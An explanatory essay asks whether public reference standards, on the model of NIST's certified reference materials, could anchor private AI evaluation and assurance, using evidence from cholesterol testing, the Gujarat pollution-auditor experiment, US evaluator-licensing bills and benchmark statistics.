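# Public reference standards as anchors for private AI evaluation and assurance

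## What reference materials do in measurement, and what the AI counterpart would be

A certified reference material is a substance sold with a certificate that states how much of something it contains, or how hard or pure it is, and how certain the maker is of that figure. Laboratories measure the material to check that their instruments read correctly. Government institutes make many of these materials. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sells more than 1,300, including notched steel bars, cement and infant formula. Private firms now test and certify artificial intelligence (AI) systems for developers, buyers, insurers and regulators, mostly without any such outside check on their own instruments. Whether governments could supply one depends on what a reference material does in an ordinary laboratory, which is well documented for blood cholesterol.

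### A vial of serum

Suppose a clinic's laboratory doubts its cholesterol analyser. It cannot check the analyser with patients' samples, because their true cholesterol levels are unknown. So a technician thaws a vial of NIST's *Standard Reference Material 1951c* (2023), a frozen human serum, and measures it like any other sample. The certificate gives total cholesterol as 241.41 ± 2.80 milligrams per decilitre, but the analyser reads 249. A second vial, certified at 152.44 ± 1.78, reads 157. Both readings are about 3 per cent too high and well outside the certified intervals, so there is a fault in either the instrument or the way staff run it, and patients have been getting inflated results.

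The laboratory now corrects its instrument. In NIST's handbook, *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments*, Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues (2020) prefer to find and remove the cause of such a bias rather than subtract the bias from later results, because the subtraction adds its own uncertainty. An analyser that reads low is arguably worse than one that reads high, because it can miss high cholesterol. Leech (2000) points out in *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Cholesterol Standards Program* that adults at low risk of heart disease repeat the test only every five years, so a missed high value can go unnoticed for a long time.

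In metrology, the science of measurement, the *measurand* is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, here the concentration of total cholesterol in serum. "Concentration of chromium in water" is too loose a description of a measurand for a certificate. Beauchamp and colleagues would name the chemical form of the chromium, the kind of water and the test method. An instrument doesn't always respond to the measurand itself. Food chemists, for example, have traditionally measured total nitrogen and reported protein.

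*Measurement uncertainty* is the stated spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. The ± 2.80 on the serum is an expanded uncertainty, U = k × u_c. Here u_c is 1.40 and combines the uncertainty from every source the chemists recognised. Multiplying it by k = 2 gives the half-width of an interval that NIST is about 95 per cent confident contains the true value.

*Traceability* is an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations that links a result to a recognised reference, with uncertainty stated at each step. The serum's value traces to the international system of units. NIST's *Standard Reference Material 911c* is nearer the top of the cholesterol chain. It is two grams of cholesterol with a certified purity of 99.2 ± 0.4 per cent, which laboratories use to prepare solutions of known strength. Every link adds uncertainty, so a clinic's result can never be more certain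 than the reference above it.

Reference materials are used either to calibrate or to validate a measurement procedure. Calibration establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the quantity being measured. Validation collects evidence that the whole procedure gives correct results. The same material cannot do both for one procedure. According to Beauchamp and colleagues, a laboratory that calibrates with a serum and then measures that serum again learns only that the instrument is steady and the arithmetic is correct.

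### How a reference material gets its certificate

A *certified reference material* (CRM) is a stable, homogeneous material with a certificate stating a property's value, its uncertainty and its traceability. NIST issues most of its CRMs under the trade name Standard Reference Material. Each part of this definition requires its own work, all of which was done for the cholesterol serum.

Solomon Park Research Laboratories, a private company, prepared the serum. It let donors' blood clot for four hours, drew off the serum, selected donations by cholesterol content, mixed them, and froze the pool in one-millilitre portions, all within 50 hours of collection. Mixing is meant to make every vial the same. To check this, NIST tested vials from across the lot and found no trend in the results by order of filling. Whether a material is homogeneous enough always depends on how it will be used. For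 example, a sediment with an even chromium content across half-gram samples may be too uneven for a method that takes only five milligrams.

A reference material must also be stable, so that its certified value still holds after shipping and years in a freezer. Producers test the effects of both where they have reason to expect a problem. NIST also keeps measuring materials after they go on sale. Its chemists have used one oyster-tissue material as a control for 19 years, and those measurements also show whether its contents have changed. If a certified value becomes suspect, NIST stops selling the material until new measurements resolve the doubt. The cholesterol serum first went on sale in 2013, and its certificate is valid until April 2030 if buyers store the serum properly.

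The next step is value assignment. NIST and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, each measured the serum by isotope dilution mass spectrometry, which compares the signal from the sample's cholesterol with the signal from an isotopically labelled form of the same molecule. The certified value is the mean of the two laboratories' results, and its uncertainty allows for the difference between them. CDC also used an older chemical method, Abell–Kendall, which gave 244.8 for the higher-level serum, about 1.4 per cent above the certified value. NIST reports that result in an appendix as non-certified.

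Even a single well-understood molecule yields slightly different numbers when measured by different methods. Still, cholesterol concentration is a method-independent measurand, because any valid method that is working properly should arrive at it. Other measurands are *operationally defined*, meaning that the procedure determines what the number means. Rockwell hardness, for example, is defined only by the Rockwell test. NIST certifies such values too, as long as the certificate identifies the procedure.

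NIST assigns a value only if its staff believe that the measurand is properly specified and the material is homogeneous and stable. If those conditions are met but accuracy, traceability or documentation falls short, it may issue a non-certified value. Development and evaluation take one or two years, and certification takes up to three more, with funding decisions in between.

To be useful in a clinic, a reference material must also have *commutability*, meaning that it behaves in measurement procedures as real samples do. Pooled, frozen serum might not behave like fresh patient samples, and an analyser could then measure the reference correctly but get patients' results wrong. A large study of an earlier lot, covering most of the major clinical systems, found no significant bias relative to fresh serum. Beauchamp and colleagues stress that such a result holds only for the procedures studied,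 so commutability has to be checked again for a new type of analyser.

### Who makes, who tests, who inspects

The example of a clinic with its own NIST vial is simplified. Beauchamp and colleagues write that, with few exceptions, NIST cannot supply enough material to meet world demand for daily use. Most of its certified reference materials (CRMs) go to commercial producers of secondary standards and other expert users, who make working materials traceable to the CRMs.

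Cholesterol testing also has a chain of laboratories. According to CLN's *Ask The Expert*, a column for laboratory professionals, CDC's reference laboratory characterises serum samples, which a network of specialised laboratories uses to stay aligned with CDC. The network works with the companies that make the tests, and CDC then monitors laboratories that use those tests. CDC keeps pools of frozen serum for the long term so that its own reference values do not drift. Tolerances widen down the chain, starting from a certified uncertainty of about 1.2 per cent on the NIST serum. CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Certification Program* at one time gave a clinical laboratory a six-month certificate of traceability if its results on six fresh samples showed a bias of at most 3 per cent and a scatter of at most 3 per cent.

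An accreditation body sends assessors to judge whether a laboratory is competent, commonly against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Broadly, a public institute makes the reference, private laboratories do the testing, and an accreditor checks the laboratories. These roles overlap in practice, since a private firm bottled the serum and CDC both keeps a reference and monitors those who use it.

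The top of the chain should be public partly because industry is unlikely to fund it. In a study of the cholesterol programme commissioned by NIST, Leech judged it unlikely that industry would have made a similar investment. Companies had little incentive to share what they knew about competing measurement methods, and buyers found the claims expensive to verify. Leech estimated that the programme's benefits were 4.47 times its costs for 1986 to 1999. The figure rests on a survey of industry, but it is also a low estimate, because it counts savings to manufacturers and laboratories and leaves out benefits to patients' health. The infant formula material is perhaps a clearer example. Only a handful of companies make formula, they compete hard, and NIST explains that none of them wants to buy its reference material from a rival.

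### What an AI test consists of

A language model is an AI system that takes in and produces text. An *evaluator* is an organisation that tests AI systems. To measure what a model can do, an evaluator usually gives it a benchmark, which is a set of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, with rules for scoring the answers. A model that gets 150 of 200 questions right scores 75 per cent. If the 200 questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the uncertainty in that score is about six points either way, at 95 per cent confidence.

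*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls metrics *reference-based* when they compare a model's output with an answer prepared in advance. Where no such answer exists, evaluators judge the output on its own qualities, often by having another language model grade it against written criteria.

An evaluator puts the questions to the model through a *harness*, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists ways two evaluators can get different scores from one model. They may word the prompt differently, allow more attempts per question, or let the model reason for longer. They may also reach the model through different hosting companies, which can serve it with "materially different capabilities".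 Answers can vary from run to run even when the randomness in the model's choice of words is set to zero. The network, a group of government AI bodies from ten jurisdictions, also asks evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of the test and report results only from another. This is the chemists' rule about calibration and validation, and the network calls breaking it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

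The term for the measurand in AI evaluation is *construct*, the ability a test is meant to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. A score is an indirect measure of that ability, roughly as nitrogen content is an indirect measure of protein.

### Benchmarks as instruments

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) was an early attempt to apply ideas from metrology to AI benchmarks. It criticised researchers for reporting the difference between two systems' results on a dataset without asking whether the dataset could detect a difference that small. It compared this to measuring the thickness of a page with a metre stick. Datasets became standards by being first or biggest, and few people questioned them after that.

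Welty and colleagues use the example of WS353, a benchmark for judging how similar two words are, which had been cited more than 1,500 times. Thirteen people rated all 353 word pairs from 0 to 10, and sixteen rated only 200 of them. The average ratings became the standard, and researchers scored an AI system by how closely its ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking. The dataset came with no instructions on how to score a system. The order in which raters saw the pairs may have affected their answers, and Welty and colleagues hold that changing the order or the guidelines makes a new instrument. They compare the collected ratings to the original metre rod, which is a reference standard, but they also call the benchmark an instrument, which is a measuring device. Whether the benchmark is a standard or a device determines what a public body would have to certify.

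The cholesterol laboratory tests an instrument of unknown quality by running a known sample through it. An AI evaluation reverses these roles, with the model as the unknown sample and the test set and its harness as the instrument. A public reference could therefore take at least three forms.

The AI counterpart could be a *reference benchmark*, a test set with fixed scoring rules that a recognised body maintains for others to measure against. The closest item in the NIST catalogue is a standard cigarette used to test whether mattresses resist ignition. US mattress makers must show that their products pass this test, in which nine cigarettes are left to smoulder on the mattress. The test used a commercial brand until 2010 and has used the NIST cigarette since. The tester applies the cigarette to the mattress, as an evaluator puts a test question to a model. NIST also sells whole instruments,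 such as an ozone photometer, where a bottled material will not do. A test set packaged with its harness would resemble one of these instruments.

A public body could instead fix a *written procedure* covering the prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring and the records to keep. Chemists accept this for operationally defined measurands such as dietary fibre, whose reference is a published method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers some of these topics, and the international network's guide builds on it. Both offer good practice, but the guide deliberately lets evaluators vary their prompts according to what they want to learn, and a reference procedure would have to remove most of that freedom.

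The reference could also be a *frozen reference model*, an AI model whose weights (the numbers set during training) never change and whose score on a given test is certified. Evaluators would run the model through their own harness. If the certificate gave 62 ± 2 and an evaluator got 55, something would be wrong with that evaluator's set-up. Such a model is the true counterpart of the serum. A weaker version of this check is already standard advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests comparing early results with the scores that developers publish, in case the evaluator has a degraded copy of the model. But those scores come from the company whose product is being tested.

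These references would catch different faults. Two evaluators using the same test set can still get different results because their harnesses differ. Running both harnesses on the same frozen model would reveal this, but it could not show whether the test measures anything worth knowing.

### What may not carry over

Metrology institutes have started to claim a role in AI testing. The UK's metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory, says in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that it and its sister institutes could provide standard datasets and quality-assured benchmarks. It considers continuing conformity assessment of AI algorithms probably outside their remit, which would keep a division of labour similar to the one in chemistry. In a draft on AI measurement, NIST staff say they do not think a single meaningful method could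 ever measure all of AI. This is not a strong objection to reference standards for AI, since chemistry needs over a thousand reference materials.

However, a certificate first needs a well-specified measurand, and AI evaluation has little groundwork for one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current methods of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. With *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public in August 2026 how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

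Some functions of a CRM look easy to reproduce for AI. A public test from a neutral maker can give rival firms a common point of comparison, and a score defined by its procedure can have a certificate, much as a hardness value can. Stability is harder to reproduce. Serum keeps its value if it stays frozen, each vial is used up when a laboratory tests it, and buying the reference does not change the patients' blood that a hospital measures. Test questions are text that anyone can copy, and developers train models on enormous quantities of text. Once a question and its answer enter the training text, which is called contamination, a model can score well by recall. The test's period of validity would then depend on what other people do with it, which storage instructions cannot control.

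Some kinds of reference are more exposed than others to being learned by the system under test. A written procedure contains no answers to memorise, and a frozen model used as a reference has stopped learning, though over time it may behave less like the newer models that evaluators are paid to test. The question for each kind of reference is which functions of a certified reference material (CRM) it can still perform in AI evaluation, and which it can't because the system under test can learn it.

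## The private market in AI evaluation and what it lacks

Clinical laboratories use public reference materials partly because their customers and accreditors expect them to. Firms that test AI systems do not yet face this expectation, and some of what they sell would not need a reference.

*AI assurance* covers the evaluation, audit and certification services that give others grounds for trusting an AI system. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software. An audit compares a company's conduct with a rule, such as a law or the company's own safety policy. A certificate is a formal statement that a product or a company's management met a published standard. Certification bodies, for example, assess how companies manage their AI systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Insurers have also started to rate AI systems. The Artificial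 Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, has drawn up AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and offers insurance to firms that pass an audit against it.

A public reference would matter mostly for capability tests, and for the audits, ratings and licences that rely on their results. It could not make a management certificate more accurate, because the certificate contains no score. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety policy needs documents and interviews more than test questions.

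### The British market

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put the British AI assurance market at over 524 firms, with an estimated 12,500 employees (about 24 per firm) and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of this market. The department thinks the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. An earlier UK government study gave £6.53 billion for the same year, also assuming favourable conditions. Because the forecasts differ so widely, it is safest to conclude only that officials expect growth.

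Developers buy tests and audits of their own models. Companies that use AI also buy assurance, often because they lack the staff to check a system themselves. In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that paired assurance firms with organisations deploying generative AI. Regulation adds to demand. The European Union's code of practice under its AI Act requires an independent assessment in certain cases, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press.

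The roadmap came from the Starmer government, which has since left office. It names four barriers to a good market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Qualifications in AI assurance exist, but it is hard to tell how good they are, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one. The department cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Firms struggle to find people who know machine learning, law and standards, and mostly train staff in-house. Clients hold back information about their systems for commercial reasons, or because nobody has told them what an evaluator needs. Research on new methods has few shared forums and weak commercial incentives, so the department announced an £11 million fund for it.

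To raise quality, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms. It chose to begin with individuals. Process certification is slow and expensive. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost. The department also worried that certificates would imply a consensus on methods that does not exist, and that firms would find it harder to change their methods afterwards. The problem with accreditation was that too few standards existed for an accreditor to apply.

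These are fair reasons for caution, but a professional register can't show that an evaluator's results are correct, even if it can show that the staff know the subject.

### Why buyers cannot see quality

A buyer who doubts an AI evaluation usually has only the report to go on, whereas a hospital that doubts its cholesterol analyser can test it on a serum of known value. A second evaluator could repeat the work, but if the two disagreed, the buyer would not know which was wrong. Waiting for events does not help much either, because the catastrophes that worry regulators most are rare, and a careless evaluator could go years without a visible mistake.

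Evaluators also have different levels of access to the system. One may get full access to a model's inner workings and another only the paperwork, yet their reports may reach the same conclusion in much the same words. Even a careful evaluator with good access may be measuring the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), a US advocacy group, accepts in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But independence would not solve the other problems the Center raises. It says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to are "notoriously difficult" to build, that there is little agreement about the key risks, and that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system.

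Buyers also can't easily compare two reports. Evaluators use different benchmarks and harnesses, so the same model may score 70 per cent on one firm's hacking test and 40 per cent on another's. The earlier UK government study also listed differing frameworks and terminology among the market's problems.

These problems matter more because the developer, who usually chooses and pays the evaluator, does not always want the truth. According to Tech Policy Press, many assessors are relatively small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess.

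A developer can get a lenient result even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators score how much a model could help with a cyberattack, and the developer wants a low score. Because the evaluators use different harnesses, their scores for the same model vary around a mean of 60, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of the five will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. A developer that knows which evaluator scores lowest and hires it can therefore expect a score of about 54. If a common reference helped the evaluators cut the standard deviation to 1 point, choosing the lowest scorer would lower the expected result by only about 1.2 points.

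A model often does better on a hard task when it has better tools, more attempts and more time, all of which the evaluator must pay for. A cheaper test for dangerous abilities therefore tends to produce lower scores, which make the model look safer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The experimental evidence on what happens when firms choose and pay their own inspectors is good, though it comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

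The formal rules were strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The economists concluded that at such prices auditors were often not taking all the measurements.

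The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules, while the rest kept the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees an audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings at the same places and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks.

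In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the re-measured value from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the re-measurements. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the re-measurements scored 0, and one whose readings were all one standard deviation too high scored 1. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

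Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

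Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The difference in reporting remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under one set of rules with its reports under the other. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose and pay them and someone might check their readings, so a lack of skill or equipment was not the main problem.

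The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. The economists argue that each part depends on the others. Re-measurement does little while plants pick their own auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor work. Nor does it help much to pay auditors more if nobody checks their work, because a plant can add a bribe. The economists also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about AI evaluation, where the conflict of interest is the same.

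### What a common reference could have supplied

A common reference could supply one part of the Gujarat arrangement, a fair comparison between the auditor's results and the checker's. The re-measurements were credible because both sides measured the same pollutants with the same technology and standard procedures. Otherwise, an auditor whose readings differed widely from the re-measurements could have blamed the method.

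AI evaluators can still make this excuse. If one evaluator gives a model a score of 55 and another gives it 70, the difference may come from their harnesses. If both had first run the same frozen reference model and reproduced its certified score, the 15-point gap would be much harder to attribute to the harnesses. AI is in one respect easier to re-measure than pollution, because a developer can keep the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

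A reference standard does not determine who assigns evaluators, who pays them or who repeats their work, so those parts of the arrangement have to come from elsewhere. A reference alone would probably have achieved little in Gujarat, where auditors could already measure accurately when they had a reason to. Likewise, an AI evaluator could test the reference model very carefully and then test a paying client's model with fewer tools and attempts.

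### Licensed verifiers in the United States

Most American proposals would keep evaluation private and have the government license the evaluators. This resembles the *regulatory markets* that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in 2023. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods.

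In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a version of this in a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 112 would create *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies licensed to audit AI developers. Each applicant would submit a plan that names the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use and explains how it would keep them up to date. The director of CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could grant a licence only if he or she found every element of the plan adequate. The director would have to revoke a licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, or if models the IVO had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

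Section 112 would not require IVOs to use the same test. The director could set minimum requirements for audits and might use that power to impose a common test. Elsewhere, the draft directs CAISI to catalogue existing metrics and test how well they work. That could be the start of a shared reference, but section 112 does not make licences depend on the findings.

The IVO must also judge something that is hard to measure. Under the draft, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two IVOs could weigh the same benefits and risks differently, and measuring again would not settle which was right. In Gujarat, by contrast, a legal limit was a number, so a second reading could show that the first was wrong.

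The developer would still hire its own IVO. The director could demand an extra audit to reproduce or validate an earlier one, which comes closest to the re-measurements in Gujarat, but the developer would again obtain it. An IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity may persuade firms to enter a risky business, but it also removes one of the stronger reasons to be careful.

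Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, they developed it as part of the same framework. It keeps the requirement that each IVO propose its own benchmarks and the provision for revoking licences over obsolete methods, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue the licences. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need an IVO.

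The bill adds a yearly audit of whether a wider group of developers follow their own published safety frameworks. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. These rules would prevent the crudest ways of buying a good report, but the developer would still choose the next year's auditor, and the wish for repeat business helped corrupt the audits in Gujarat. The US Comptroller General would report every year on whether IVOs were staying independent of the industry (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

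None of this is law. LegiScan, a legislation tracker, lists the bill as referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a co-sponsor was pushing for a committee to take it up in September. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

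The states have moved faster. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing and verification duties on developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. If the bill passed, states probably could not require frontier developers to use a shared reference, and that decision would rest mostly with the federal licensing office.

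The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign an auditor to each job instead of letting the developer choose one. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and collect fees from companies that opt in. The Federation prefers private auditors under federal oversight partly because, in its view, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

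This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, since it includes both neutral assignment and shared funding. But its four main recommendations don't include having a second team repeat a sample of the tests. The opt-in fee is also a weakness, because a developer that expected a bad result could presumably stay out.

### Competing methods and a shared anchor

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see the freedom to choose methods as its main strength. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law", because both AI and good practice will change. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, also welcomes a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

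They have a good case, because a test that the government fixes today may be too easy in a year, and a public body may be slow to replace it. If every evaluator used the same test, any flaw in it would affect every result, and developers would know exactly what to prepare for. Evaluators with different methods might also notice dangers that a single official test left out. Britain's concern about certifying a consensus that does not exist applies here too.

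But competition improves a service only when buyers can recognise better work and want it. Under the FRONTIER Act the buyer is the developer, who may well prefer an easier test. The Under Secretary would have to keep the tests strict, but would receive plans that name different benchmarks, with no common result to show which is stricter. The rule on obsolete methods also lacks a common point of comparison. An IVO's test is much easier to show to be obsolete if another test, which the government trusts, detects an ability that the IVO's test misses.

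In chemistry these two aims rarely conflict. Rival companies sell cholesterol analysers that work in different ways, and NIST's serum shows whether an analyser gets the right answer, however it is built. A licensing office could do much the same for AI by letting each IVO choose its own tests, as long as the IVO also ran a common one and reported the result. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow this, since it has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments. But the arrangement would work only for abilities that a test can score. Whether a developer's governance is adequate would remain a matter of judgement, and there the choice of who hires the IVO would matter more than any reference.

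## Giving an AI test a certified value

A licensing office that wanted every verifier to run the same test would need a certificate for it. A test has no score until a model takes it, so the certificate would have to name a fixed version of a model and give its score, perhaps 80.0 ± 3.5 per cent on 500 questions. A chemist would want to know what quantity the 80 per cent measures before considering the uncertainty of 3.5.

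### Quantities that exist only within a procedure

"Reasoning" and "safety" have no agreed unit. Chemists who disagree about a cholesterol measurement can go back to a weighed amount of the pure substance. But if one test of reasoning gives a model 80 per cent and another gives it 60, nobody has an independent method to show which is nearer the truth. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman point out that evaluators often claim to have measured an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, when their benchmark measured only accuracy at answering maths problems.

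Metrologists have faced a similar problem for about a century. To measure the Rockwell hardness of hard steel, a technician presses a diamond cone into it under a light load, adds a much heavier load, removes the heavier load and reads how much deeper the cone sits than it did at first. The hardness is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 millimetres of added depth. Using a different cone or load means using a different scale. There is no truer hardness behind the number for a better instrument to find, but NIST still certifies Rockwell hardness values.

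The octane number of petrol is an even closer parallel. It expresses how well a fuel resists knocking, which is ignition at the wrong moment in the cylinder. A laboratory burns the fuel in a standard one-cylinder engine and looks for the blend of two pure liquids, iso-octane and heptane, that knocks equally badly. Petrol that matches a blend with 95 per cent iso-octane has an octane number of 95. Laboratories use two standard procedures, and the one with the faster engine and hotter mixture commonly gives a result 8 to 10 points lower for the same petrol. Both results are correct, and American filling stations post their average.

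An AI certificate could likewise define its measurand as the percentage of 500 listed questions that a named model answers correctly with a fixed prompt, one attempt per question, a fixed limit on reasoning and a fixed answer key. Two evaluators who got 80 and 60 per cent with different prompts would then have measured different quantities, as with the two octane numbers.

The marking scheme has to be part of the definition too. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) tests language models on Vietnam's school-leaving exams, where some questions ask whether each of four statements is true. A candidate who gets three of the four right receives 0.50 of a point, although proportional marking would give 0.75. The models got exactly three right in 17.6 per cent of these questions. Marking those answers alone proportionally would have raised the models' scores on that part of the exam by 4.4 percentage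 points.

This deals with the complaint about units, but it does not make the number useful. Engineers use Rockwell hardness because they know roughly how it relates to the strength of a steel, and drivers care about octane because engines knock less on higher-octane fuel. That knowledge came from separate work on steel parts and car engines, and nobody has done the equivalent work for most AI benchmarks.

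A fixed procedure is also a fairer test of steel than of AI models. The diamond cone meets every block in the same way, while a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another. For this reason, the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves prompts flexible but recommends scoring every answer by the same criteria. If a certificate fixes the prompt, its value describes the model and the prompt together, and may well understate the dangerous abilities that worry a regulator. A reference procedure could instead fix the effort, for example by allowing an engineer 20 hours to find the best prompt for each model, but the results would be harder to reproduce because they would depend partly on the engineer.

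NIST has meanwhile been helping organisations build their own tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's draft AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method for designing a custom evaluation instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". The result is a TEVV-Athlon, a series of events that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure about an AI system. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. A hospital's custom test will probably fit the hospital better than any public one, but its score would mean little to a bank. Organisations could combine the two approaches by including a certified common test as one of the events.

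### What the plus-or-minus covers

The ± 3.5 on the imaginary certificate comes from a standard formula. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 3.5 points either way.

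That interval is wide by chemists' standards. NIST's cholesterol serum has an expanded uncertainty of about 1.2 per cent of the certified value. To match that, a test on which a model scores 80 per cent would need roughly 6,700 questions, while GPQA-Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, has 198.

The formula also assumes that the 500 questions are a random draw from a larger set. In February 2026 NIST published a statistical report on this assumption, AI 800-3. NIST's summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance on the wider set of similar questions they represent. Evaluators usually report a single percentage without saying which they mean. The best estimate is much the same for both, but the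 uncertainty differs.

Suppose the model always answers 350 of the 500 questions correctly, always fails 50, and gets the other 100 right half the time. Its expected score is 80 per cent. Its measured score on these 500 questions is uncertain only because of chance on those 100, and averaging repeated attempts reduces that uncertainty. An estimate of its score on the wider set of questions that could have been on the test also depends on which 500 were written, and repeated attempts don't reduce that uncertainty.

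| Attempts per question | Accuracy on these 500 questions | Accuracy on the wider set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 ± 2.0 | 80 ± 3.5 |
| 10 | 80 ± 0.6 | 80 ± 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 80 exactly | 80 ± 2.9 |

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly on one attempt, n the number of questions, and k the number of attempts at each question. The squared standard error of benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by nk. For generalised accuracy, it is that same quantity plus the variance of the pᵢ across questions divided by n. This added term does not depend on k, so the right-hand column of the table hardly changes.

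NIST tried its methods on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave intervals that were too wide. In the first row of the table, for example, it would give 3.5 instead of 2.0. The formula was valid for generalised accuracy, although more attempts per question made the estimate more precise. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. When a buyer reads that one model beat another "significantly", the result may therefore apply only to a particular set of 198 questions.

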